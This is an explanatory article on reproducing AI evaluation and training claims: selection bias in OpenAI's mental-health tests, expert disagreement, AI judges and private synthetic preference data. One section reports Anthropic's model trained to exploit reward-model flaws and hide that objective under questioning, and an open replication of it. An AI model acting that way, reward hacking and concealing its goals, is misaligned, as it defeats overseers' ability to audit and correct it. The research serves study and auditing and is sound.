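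Without the failure rates, readers also cannot tell how precise the clinicians' 52% figure is. Assuming they graded 315 independent answers from each model, the usual 95% margin of error would put the true reduction between about 40% and 62% if GPT-4o failed half the time, and between about 13% and 73% if it failed one time in ten. OpenAI's published results are consistent with either failure rate.

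### How selection can create an improvement

OpenAI had a good reason to choose test conversations likely to draw out bad answers, since it could not learn which problems to fix from a test that every model passes. But choosing conversations this way can make a model appear to improve when it has not changed.

Suppose a model fails any prompt 10% of the time, purely at random. Its developer runs it on 10,000 prompts and keeps the roughly 1,000 that fail as a test. When the developer runs the same model on those prompts again, each still has a 10% chance of failure, so about 100 fail. This looks like a 90% improvement, even though the model hasn't changed. The effect is called regression to the mean.

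Real failures usually reflect both bad luck and lasting weakness. Suppose the model fails 500 of the 10,000 prompts every time and has a random 5% chance of failing each of the others. The first run produces about 975 failures. On a second run, the model fails about 524 of those prompts again, an apparent improvement of 46%. This is within the range OpenAI's clinicians reported. Nothing public suggests that their figures arose this way, but OpenAI has not published enough about how it chose the conversations and collected GPT-4o's answers to rule it out.

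The simplest remedy is to rerun the old model after choosing the prompts and count only the failures from that rerun. In the purely random case, the unchanged model would then fail about 100 prompts on each run, and the apparent improvement would disappear. OpenAI appears to have done this in its automated tests. It ran the August GPT-5 retrospectively on its mental-health and emotional-reliance tests, which did not exist when that model launched. The August model still failed the mental-health test about 73% of the time, so luck in choosing the prompts is unlikely to explain the new model's much better score.

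Fresh answers still leave a bias if the test prompts were chosen because one model failed them. Suppose two models each fail 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts every time, and the two sets of failures are unrelated. On a test made from the old model's failures, the old model fails all 1,000 prompts and the new one fails only about 100. The new model appears to have about 90% fewer failures, although the two are equally reliable on the full set. The result would reverse if the test were made from the new model's failures.

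OpenAI's scores could partly reflect this bias. Failures fell by 90% on the new mental-health test and by 95% on the new emotional-reliance test, compared with 47% and 44% on two existing self-harm tests. Tests built around the old models' weaknesses could produce that gap. But OpenAI had also worked on self-harm for longer, so there may have been fewer easy improvements left.

Developers could let readers check for both problems without publishing a single prompt. They would need to disclose:

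- which models' failures they used to choose the prompts;
- whether they collected new answers from the old model after choosing them;
- the failure rate of each model, as well as the relative reduction;
- both models' failure rates on a random sample of prompts, chosen without looking at either model's answers.

The random sample would be the most useful of these. In the purely random case and the two-model example, it would show a failure rate of about 10% on both sides.

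### The dispute over Google's breast-screening study

Medical researchers had a similar argument in 2020. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) reported that a Google system could surpass human experts at predicting breast cancer from X-rays. The system reduced false positives by 5.7 percentage points on scans from the United States and by 1.2 points on scans from the United Kingdom. Google did not publish the scans, the trained model or the training code. It said the code depended heavily on internal tools.

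That October, *Nature*, which had published the study, printed a response by Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They looked for the settings another team would need to retrain the system's three neural networks. For two of them, they could not find the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, or the number of passes through the training data. They argued that a written description cannot replace code, because small details in the code can change the results, and that patients' privacy is no reason to withhold the code. If the scans had to stay private, they said, Google should at least release the system's predictions and the correct labels so that others could redo the statistics. If a dataset could not be shared with the wider scientific community, they wanted some "highly-trained,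 independent investigators" to have access and verify the analysis.

McKinney and several colleagues replied in the same issue. The British scans, their largest source of data, came from a database that any researcher could apply to use. Google had helped fund the database, and another group had already published results from it. The American scans belonged to a hospital system that had approved sharing them with Google as a trusted party, and Google had no right to pass them on. Google published an addendum with the missing settings and more detail on how it had randomly altered images during training.

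McKinney and colleagues still withheld the code and the model. In their reply, they argued that much of the code built on software Google had already released, and that much of the rest was of "scant scientific value". They cited medical-device rules, unsettled liability, the need to keep development commercially sustainable and the risk that a model could reveal information about its training data as reasons for withholding the model. They did not directly answer the request for predictions and labels.

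The British database did help outside scrutiny, since other teams could test their own systems on scans from the same source. But they could not run Google's system on it, and the larger of the two reductions in false positives came from the American scans, which they could not obtain from Google.

The addendum was also limited to details that the critics had known to ask for, a limit that the later dispute over RLHF makes clearer. Few readers of a paper about reading comprehension would think to ask whether the reward model had the text. McKinney and colleagues believed that skilled investigators could learn from their written description and build on it. But a skilled team working only from Wen and colleagues' description might well have given both models the full story, and could then have gotten a different result without ever learning why.

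Doctors eventually learn whether most breast-screening patients had cancer, so another hospital that can get a copy of a breast-screening system can test it against its own records. But no later record settles whether a chatbot answered a suicidal user well, so checking that result depends more on the original conversations and grading instructions. OpenAI describes no procedure for outside psychiatrists to apply to see them.

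## Can the result be repeated with other people's labels?

Outsiders who cannot obtain a developer's labels can collect their own or use a public set. A psychiatrist who doubts OpenAI's self-harm result could try to replicate it with new clinicians and conversations, needing only access to the models from OpenAI. If the new group finds no improvement, it may be because OpenAI's claim is wrong, the new conversations were too easy, or the new graders had a different idea of a good answer.

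### How much a failure proves

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a reader is 70% confident in a claim before anyone tries to repeat the study. If the claim is true, a repeat succeeds 90% of the time on the original data but 60% of the time on substitute data, which may not fit the question as well. If the claim is false, a repeat on either kind of data succeeds 10% of the time by chance.

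Suppose that of 100 claims like this one, 70 are true and 30 are false. On the original data, 7 true claims and 27 false ones fail, so a failed claim has about a 21% chance of being true. On substitute data, 28 true claims and 27 false ones fail, which raises that chance to about 51%.

| Confidence in the claim | Original data | Substitute data |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repeat | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| After a failure | 0.21 | 0.51 |
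| After a success | 0.95 | 0.93 |

A successful replication on substitute data is almost as strong evidence as one on the original data. If the replication fails, a developer who blames the substitute data would be right about half the time, so the reader learns little about whether the original result holds.

A second failure on substitute data lowers confidence to 0.32 and a third lowers it to 0.17, but only if the attempts are independent. If three teams use the same flawed public dataset, their failures count as one.

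Researchers can also first check whether the new clinicians can tell a current model from a much weaker one from 2022. If they can't, their failure to find OpenAI's improvement is weak evidence against it. If they can, a true claim might replicate 80% of the time with their labels, and a failure would then lower confidence in the claim to 0.34.

A successful replication can also be misleading. If graders in both studies favour long answers and the new model writes longer ones, a false claim might replicate 40% of the time, and a success would raise confidence in the claim only to 0.78.

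### The summarisation study with public labels

In 2020, OpenAI used human preferences to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and published the labels. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, used those labels to rebuild the training from scratch. (PPO is the algorithm that adjusts the model in the last step of RLHF.) They had 116,722 posts with human-written summaries and 92,858 comparisons between summaries. They trained open Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and ran each size four times with different random seeds.

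OpenAI had found that larger models trained this way write better summaries, and the same was true in the new runs. GPT-3.5, used in place of human judges, chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time.

Two runs of the smallest model went badly wrong. They earned a higher reward than the other runs, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. The models had changed a lot from their starting point and had begun to leave out the spaces between words. A team that did only one run at that size might have gotten one of these and concluded that OpenAI's method does not work.

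Even with the labels and OpenAI's code, the team had to work out more than 20 details of the training. For example, OpenAI's code shortened a long post by dropping its last paragraph instead of cutting the text at a fixed point. Another detail was how to handle the symbol that marks the end of a summary. Many programs also use this symbol as filler, and a model trained that way may never learn to stop writing. The team also used the code to correct a small error in a formula in OpenAI's paper. They still had to guess at some steps, such as whether OpenAI gave a fixed score of -1 to summaries without an end marker.

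OpenAI had collected the labels in numbered batches and documented little about how the batches differed. The smallest reward model picked the human-preferred summary 77% of the time in one batch and 51% in another, which is about chance. Outsiders cannot tell whether the raters in the lower-scoring batch were careless or had harder pairs to judge.

This work falls between a reproduction and a replication because it used OpenAI's labels but new models, mostly new code and a new final judge, GPT-3.5. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, while the two larger ones agreed on 73% and 77%. Part of the advantage of larger models could therefore reflect GPT-3.5's preferences, although the larger reward models also predicted the human labels better.

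### Anthropic's model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it. The model had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, and to conceal this. Outsiders could not examine the model. That December, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a public version from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

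They started with the same invented documents as the original, which describe 52 such flaws. In the next stage, they replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. An AI classifier scored the answers, so there were no human labels to prevent publication. In the last stage, they trained the model to resist questions about its objective.

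The most important results matched the original ones. The new model exploited five flaws it had read about but the team had kept out of the later training, which suggests it had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits. After the last stage, it almost never confessed under automated questioning.

Two other ways of drawing out the secret gave different results. In the original, having the model write the user's next message revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person did so in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero in the new model.

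Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times. At a true rate of 1.2%, 100 samples would contain no confession about 30% of the time, so the first difference could easily be chance. At 11.4%, the odds of seeing none are about one in 180,000, so the second difference must be real. It has several possible causes, because the team changed the underlying model and the training method and left out a tag that the original placed before each document.

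The training method is a plausible cause. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) gave small models harmless quirks, such as bringing up Italian food or submarines, either by mixing examples into the normal preference training or by adding a separate round of training afterwards. The method strongly affected how well researchers could find the quirk inside the model.

Sam Marks, the first author of the original paper, also worked on the replication, so it was not fully independent. The replication also did not repeat the investigation by human teams. But anyone can now download the model and data and try.

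### What open labels revealed about Olmo 3

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the training data, recipes and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. The preference data, part of a collection called Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs of answers. People labelled few of these pairs. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers either treated a stronger model's answer as better or had a GPT model choose.

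In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tried to predict from the pairs alone what a model would learn from them. They ran both answers in each pair through a model and recorded which of its internal features, roughly its concepts, were more active on the preferred answer. Then they trained the model and compared its behaviour before and after. Their predictions for the dataset as a whole explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed, and their predictions for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt explained 58%.

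One prediction was that the data would teach models to comply with harmful requests. Training did reduce refusals of such requests in tests on four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. It also reduced refusals of harmless requests, which was welcome. The largest model had trained on Tulu 3, a similar open dataset.

The team could then look up the pairs responsible. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a prompt set in a fictional world without ethics, where the AI has to find a dealer for a certain substance. The preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses. In earlier work on Olmo 2, Goodfire removed the pairs it suspected and retrained the model, which cut one harmful behaviour by 63%. Keeping the pairs but swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels cut it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were the wrong way round.

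Training on Dolci also made models invent more web links on sensitive topics and flatter users who proposed nonsensical physics theories. Bhalla and colleagues tried to fix both problems but got a statistically reliable improvement only on the links, and that fix was partial. Goodfire builds these techniques into a product, so it has an interest in presenting them well, but other researchers can rerun the work on the same data. Leon Bergen of Goodfire told Ai2 (2026) that the team could change one part of the training and compare the result with the official Olmo models, so it didn't have to guess which part had caused an effect.

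Dolci also shows how substitute data can make a true claim look false. Suppose a company reports that preference training on its private labels made its model refuse more dangerous requests. An outsider who tried the same method with Dolci would get a model that refuses fewer of them. Before Goodfire's analysis, the outsider would probably have blamed the company's method.

### Public data from human raters

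A researcher who wants human judgements has several public collections to choose from, but few of them cover dangerous or clinical questions.

| Dataset | Raters | Were they experts? | Main limit for checking safety claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions | In part: science, code and language raters had to qualify | The developers removed unsafe prompts |
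| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | No | Covers everyday questions and values |
| HealthBench | 262 physicians wrote criteria; 186 of them graded answers | Yes | Covers health in general, mostly with model-written conversations |
| Jafari and colleagues' mental-health ratings | Three psychiatrists | Yes | Only 360 answers |

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that NVIDIA released for anyone to use, including commercially. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed work experience in software, and raters of questions in other languages had to be fluent in them. Raters of the general questions, which made up 46% of the total, had no such requirement. Three to five people judged each pair and gave a short reason for their choice.

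The reported agreement between raters is 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But Wang and colleagues calculated this after keeping only the three judgements in each set that agreed most and dropping the pairs on which those three still differed widely. This filtering probably improves the training data, but the 0.89 does not measure how often qualified people disagree. A second team that kept all its judgements should expect a lower figure.

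Meta's Community Alignment dataset was designed to preserve disagreement between raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, from raters who earned $28 to $90 an hour depending on their education and country. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the dataset shows which rater made which choice. Anthropic's 2022 dataset has one rater per prompt and does not identify them, so it can't be used to measure disagreement.

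Zhang and colleagues also found that the available answers limit what raters can express. They surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 models. In English, the models' answers fitted only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all the answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression. For the dataset, they therefore asked a model to write several answers that reflect diverse values. A replication that offers raters two nearly identical answers could also miss a real difference of opinion.

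OpenAI's HealthBench contains criteria and grades rather than preferences. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical test, counts 48,562 criteria in HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), researchers outside OpenAI used these criteria and HealthBench's instructions for the automatic grader to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results on medical questions. They could also compare a grader's verdicts with 6,200 published grades from HealthBench's physicians, so they didn't need to hire doctors for this comparison.

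The closest public match to OpenAI's self-harm test is in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). The team wrote 90 prompts that resemble messages from people with problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions or eating disorders, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. Three psychiatrists rated every answer for safety and quality. Because none of the prompts came from real users, the team could publish everything. But the set has no answers from GPT-4o, so it cannot test OpenAI's comparison directly.

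New labels for an evaluation like this need not cost much. If three clinicians each spent five minutes on each of 630 answers, the work would take about 158 hours. At $90 an hour, the top rate for Community Alignment, that comes to about $14,000. Psychiatrists would probably charge more, but even at several times that rate, the labels would cost far less than a small contract for training data.

### Labels for another model's answers

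Claims about training methods are harder to replicate with borrowed labels. Preference data works best when it is on-policy, meaning raters compared answers from the model in training or a closely related one. A comparison only shows which of two particular answers is better. If an older model's typical mistake was to refuse bluntly, labels on its answers will mostly train a new model not to do that, and will do little to correct the new model's own mistakes, such as gently agreeing with a user's delusion. Lambert notes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented, although several developers' reports are consistent with it.

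*RewardBench 2* (2025) provides some of the best evidence. It used 17 reward models to train the same language model, whose average score on nine tests started at 54.1. The score rose to about 60 with reasonably good reward models built from a close relative of the language model. It was significantly lower when the reward model came from a different line of models, even if that reward model had scored near the top when tested alone. It was also lower when the reward model had learned from a different set of prompts.

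*CroCo* (2026) reports a similar effect with preference pairs. EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, improved in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on pairs of its own answers. With pairs from another model, aya-3B, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing.

The rule has exceptions. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), Llama-3 consistently gained more from its own answers, but Zephyr did worse with its own answers unless it had first trained on other models'. The summarisation study is also encouraging, because the labels OpenAI collected years before Pythia existed still worked. Huang and colleagues built both the reward model and the summariser from Pythia, which avoided the mismatch that did the most harm in *RewardBench 2*.

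A team that tested a company's training method with HelpSteer3-Preference would be using labels on answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024. If the method failed, the age of those answers could be one reason. The psychiatrist who only wants to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o does not have this problem, because the new labels would be used to evaluate fresh answers from those two models, not to train a model.

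### When experts disagree

Two groups of experts will never give identical labels, which limits how closely a replication can match the original. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes-or-no grades of whether an answer met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. In HealthBench's own analysis, physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the criterion, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them about as often.

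A simple model can estimate the highest rate at which a new grader could be expected to match one expert's labels. Suppose every case has a majority view among experts, and each expert independently gives that view with the same probability. If two experts agree 75% of the time, that probability must be about 85%. A grader who always gave the majority view would then match about 85% of a single expert's labels, and a fresh expert would match 75%. If outside clinicians could regrade OpenAI's responses and matched 74% of the original labels, they would agree with OpenAI's experts about as well as those experts agreed with each other.

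Disagreement can also shrink the reported improvement. Suppose the old model truly gives undesired answers 40% of the time and the new one 20%, a reduction of half. If graders mislabel 5% of answers at random, they will report 41% and 23%, a reduction of 44%. If they mislabel 15%, the rates become 43% and 29%, and the reduction falls to 33%. Two panels could therefore report different improvements for the same pair of models, and collecting more answers would not remove the difference.

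Better-written test cases might reduce disagreement a little. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the odds of physicians disagreeing more than doubled when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but real medical uncertainty had no such effect. Missing information still explained just 3% or so of the variation in disagreement. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they graded, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in grades, while 82% was specific to the case or random.

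Jafari and colleagues found that three psychiatrists disagreed even though they had the same instructions. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 would mean that the ratings reflected only differences between the answers. Researchers usually want at least 0.40. Agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm, and on one of the eight rating factors the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. Some differences between the psychiatrists were consistent, and reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

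In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their scores. One put safety first, one cared most about keeping the person engaged, and one gave more weight to the person's culture. Averaging their scores would produce a compromise that none of them holds. Three people cannot show how common each approach is among psychiatrists, but they do show that a panel's result can depend on who is on it. If OpenAI's graders mostly put safety first and a second panel mostly valued engagement, the two could reach opposite verdicts on a model that had become quicker to recommend a crisis line.

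More raters would make a panel less dependent on a few people's views, but the number needed may be large. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took into account that the same rater tends to judge in the same way across many items. By one measure, this raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 for toxic comments. These figures may not carry over to clinicians. If they did, having 100 clinicians rate each of OpenAI's 630 responses would require 63,000 judgements, and the $14,000 study would cost more than $470,000.

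## Can synthetic data replace the private labels?

"Synthetic data" can refer to two different substitutes here. A language model could make as many judgements as a large panel of clinicians for a small fraction of the cost, and outsiders could run one without OpenAI's help, but it would have to grade answers as the clinicians would. Alternatively, OpenAI could generate and publish an artificial dataset, which would have to resemble the private one without revealing what any individual record contains.

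### How AI feedback works

Training on AI feedback follows the same route as RLHF, with a model in place of the human raters:

1. People write down what makes a good answer, either as general principles or as a rubric for one kind of question.
2. A language model writes two or more answers to each prompt.
3. Another model, the judge, receives the principles, the prompt and the answers, and picks the better answer or scores each one.
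4. Developers train a reward model on these choices, or train the language model on the pairs directly.

To evaluate a finished model, developers stop after the third step and count the verdicts.

In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model supplied the harmlessness labels by comparing pairs of answers against written principles, while people still supplied the helpfulness labels. In 2023, Stanford's AlpacaFarm used models to imitate crowdworkers, and training methods ranked in much the same order with imitated labels as with real ones. UltraFeedback, from the same year, is a large public set of answers scored by GPT-4. Lambert explains that developers turn such scores into preference data by pairing the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a random lower-scoring one.

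AI labels spread because they are cheap and quick. Lambert adds in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that they only worked once models as capable as GPT-4 arrived. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what share of their preference data now comes from people.

AI feedback still requires some expert input, because somebody has to write the principles. To get a model to grade answers as OpenAI's clinicians did, an outsider would still need OpenAI's private taxonomies or a rubric written by other clinicians.

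### How closely AI labels match expert labels

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies in which a model judged another system's output. In the thirteen that reported how often the judge agreed with experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. The median was higher than the 55–75% agreement among HealthBench's physicians, but the tasks were different, and many in the reviewed studies were easier.

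Simple agreement is also flattering when most answers deserve the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In one reviewed study, 80% agreement came with a kappa of 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. Another judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, because almost any verdict will match one expert when the experts disagree.

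Some models come close to physicians when there is a correct answer to check against. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians and nine models mark short answers to medical exam-style questions. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a kappa of 0.69 with the physicians' consensus, compared with 0.71 for the physicians themselves. Physicians could decline to judge a question outside their expertise, and did so more often on hard questions. Seven of the nine models almost never declined, so their labels don't show which questions were beyond their knowledge.

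In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a DeepSeek model reached 0.65 after the researchers dropped one expert who disagreed with the others. A senior physician then reviewed 74 disagreements. The paper reports that the model relied more on wording shared with the reference answer and often missed contextual errors.

The work closest to OpenAI's mental-health tests is *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026). With help from psychologists and psychiatrists, the team wrote seven yes-or-no criteria for replies to users with psychosis, such as whether the reply validates a delusion. Two human raters applied these to 64 replies and reached a kappa of 0.80 with each other. Three models reached kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75 with the raters' agreed labels. A majority vote of the three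 reached 0.74, no better than the best single model.

Legal judgement seems harder to imitate. Four legal experts checked a model's grades on 50 appeal cases for *AppellateGen* (2026), and the kappa was 0.45. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but it is moderate on the usual scale.

Models also struggle to judge answers whose fault is an omission. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and asked whether the answers allowed for the gap. Four AI judges approved 66–84% of a sample of 50 answers. Two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, and the second figure is within the models' range, so whether the judges were too lenient depends partly on which clinician is right.

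| Study | What the model judged | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Reese and colleagues | Replies to users with psychosis, on seven yes-or-no criteria | 0.56–0.75 |
| Philipp and colleagues | Short answers to German medical questions | 0.69 (best of nine models) |
| *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* | Open answers to Polish exam questions | 0.65 |
| *AppellateGen* | Appeal judgments written by models | 0.45 |
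| Afrasyab | Whether answers allow for missing information | 0.20–0.43 |

These studies used different judges and tasks, so the order of the rows is only suggestive. But Li and colleagues also found that agreement was generally higher on well-defined tasks with fixed rubrics than on open-ended ones, and counselling was among the areas with the lowest agreement.

### Comparing whole systems

A safety claim usually needs a judge to rank models correctly, which is a different test from matching individual labels. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), Feng, Patel and colleagues asked 149 US physicians to compare answers from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool. The physicians made 1,156 comparisons on real clinical questions from their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote each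 answer. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

Physicians and model judges generally agreed that OpenEvidence was best, but they ranked the other three systems differently. On a scale from -1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), agreement with the physicians' rankings averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and -0.20 for GPT-5.5. Four systems make six pairs, so on average Gemini put about 4.4 pairs in the physicians' order and GPT-5.5 about 2.4, compared with three for guessing. Combining the judges gave -0.07, slightly worse than guessing.

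Those correlations probably make the models look slightly worse than they are. Physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally for accuracy, so the order of those two was nearly random. Physicians who saw the same pair also agreed only 74–77% of the time. OpenEvidence supplied the questions and sent out the surveys, which is a reason to be cautious about its first-place ranking. OpenEvidence's role matters less for the comparison between physicians and models, since both judged the same answers.

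There is less evidence on safety outside medicine. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that LLM judges' accuracy often fell to near chance on answers to red-team prompts, though the test left out the easy cases and its human labellers were not specialists.

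High average agreement in an earlier study is not enough to show that a model can replace a particular panel. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model matches the remaining annotators about as well as an excluded human annotator does. On nine of the paper's ten datasets, at least one model passed. Researchers should run such a test separately for each criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which even the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria.

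### When the judge resembles the model under test

Suppose an outsider checks OpenAI's self-harm claim by having one GPT model grade another's answers. The two may have learned from similar data and share gaps in knowledge. If both treat a harmful phrase as supportive, the model under test will use it and the judge will approve it, so the score partly measures how similar the two models are.

In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, particularly on accuracy and clinical usefulness, but the physicians ranked it last on all five qualities they rated. Four of the five models that Philipp and colleagues tested for this bias also rated their own answers more favourably than unrelated models did. In Afrasyab's study, the bias was large enough to change which model looked safest.

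A judge can also favour a model trained on its output. *Preference Leakage* (2025) scored how much judges favoured student models trained on data from a related model. The score averaged 23.6% when the judge itself had generated the training data and 19.3% when a model descended from the judge had generated it. It was 8.9% when the data came from another model in the same series and 2.8% when it came from an unrelated one. A developer that trains on one model's labels and then uses that model as the judge will therefore tend to overestimate how well the training worked.

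Using a judge from another company helps, and Reese and colleagues did so. Outsiders can also have clinicians label a sample of the answers and use it to correct the judge. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relationship:

reported rate = F + (T - F) × true rate

When the judge is looking for undesired answers, T is the share of them that it catches and F is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose two models both give undesired answers 20% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers from either model. It catches 90% of the old model's undesired answers but only 60% of the new model's, because it shares a blind spot with the new model. The measured rates will be 22% for the old model and 16% for the new one, a relative drop of 27%, although the true rate hasn't changed.

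If clinicians measure T and F for each model, the formula gives 20% for both. Using the average catch rate of 75% for both models instead gives corrected rates of about 24% and 16%, which increases the false improvement to 35%. The clinicians therefore have to label more than 100 answers from each model, because 100 would include only about 20 undesired ones, too few to measure that model's catch rate precisely.

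### Making an artificial copy of a private dataset

A company could also train a model on its private records and have it write similar ones. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "common and dangerous misconception" that such synthetic data is automatically private. Models can memorise their training data, so a synthetic conversation may be nearly identical to a real user's.

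Differential privacy puts a limit on this. Take any two datasets, D and D', that differ in a single record. A procedure A, such as one that generates artificial data, is differentially private if for every set S of possible outputs:

P[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D') is in S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one record cannot make any output much more likely. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero, one record can change a probability by a factor of at most 2.7 at ε = 1, 55 at ε = 4, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a certain record is in the data can then become at most 73% sure at ε = 1 and 98% sure at ε = 4.

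Differential privacy's limit applies to each record, and one person may have contributed many. If a psychiatrist contributed 200 labels, a guarantee for each label protects the psychiatrist much less. Differential privacy also doesn't hide what many records have in common. If half the transcripts in a dataset contain the same dangerous instructions, a faithful synthetic copy may contain them too.

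Noisy training is one of the two usual methods for producing private synthetic text. Software calculates how each record would change the model, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. The trained model can then write as many new records as the company wants. Ponomareva and colleagues consider this the best method for text when there is enough data and computing power, but the raw records must go through the training software.

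The other method avoids that. An ordinary model writes candidate records from public information, and software gives a vote to the candidate most similar to each private record. The software adds noise to the totals, keeps the candidates with the most votes, has the model write variations on them, and repeats the process. Because the model never trains on the private records, it may not capture the style of a specialised field. *DP-RFT* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses noisy similarity scores as a reward for training the model that writes the candidates. In tests on texts including medical abstracts and chatbot conversations, this produced more realistic and useful text than selection alone. The data's owner can calculate the scores on its own machines and release only the noisy scores.

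### What private preference data costs in quality

In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, Gao and Yang (2026) present what they believe is the first method for generating differentially private preference data. The method converts each private pair of answers into numbers representing how the preferred answer differs from the rejected one. It then groups similar differences and trains a small reward model on each group, adding noise at each stage. Another language model writes five answers to each of many public prompts. A reward model, chosen at random with probability proportional to its group's size, scores the five answers. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a new preference pair, so no private prompt or answer appears in the result.

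To test the method, Gao and Yang treated three public datasets as if they were private, including Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. They trained the same small model, Pythia 2.8B, on either the real or the artificial pairs. They then used GPT-4o to judge how often the trained model's answers beat the preferred answers in a test set.

| Dataset | Real data, no privacy | Artificial, no privacy noise | Artificial, ε = 4 | Artificial, ε = 0.5 |
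|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant conversations | 8.2% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic's comparisons | 38.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Reddit summaries | 64.5% | 72.2% | 68.6% | 67.5% |

Even the strictest setting lowered performance by only about two to five percentage points. All the synthetic datasets also produced better models than the real data did. This is useful for a developer who wants a good model, but it should concern anyone trying to reproduce a result, because a faithful copy should perform about as well as the original.

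Much of the difference comes from the model that writes the candidate answers. Training a newer model, Qwen-3-4B, on the real OpenAssistant data gave a win rate of 59%. Training it on synthetic data at ε = 4 gave 87% when a Qwen model had written the candidate answers and 52% when a Llama model had. Both synthetic versions used the same private preferences. An outsider who received the Qwen version would greatly overestimate how useful the company's labels were, and one who received the Llama version would underestimate it.

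Gao and Yang also tried to detect which private records had gone into the training. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, their attack scored 74 against Qwen trained on the real data and about 51 against Qwen trained on synthetic data. But it also scored about 51 when the synthetic data had no privacy noise, so it can't measure how much protection the noise added.

### Flipping labels at random

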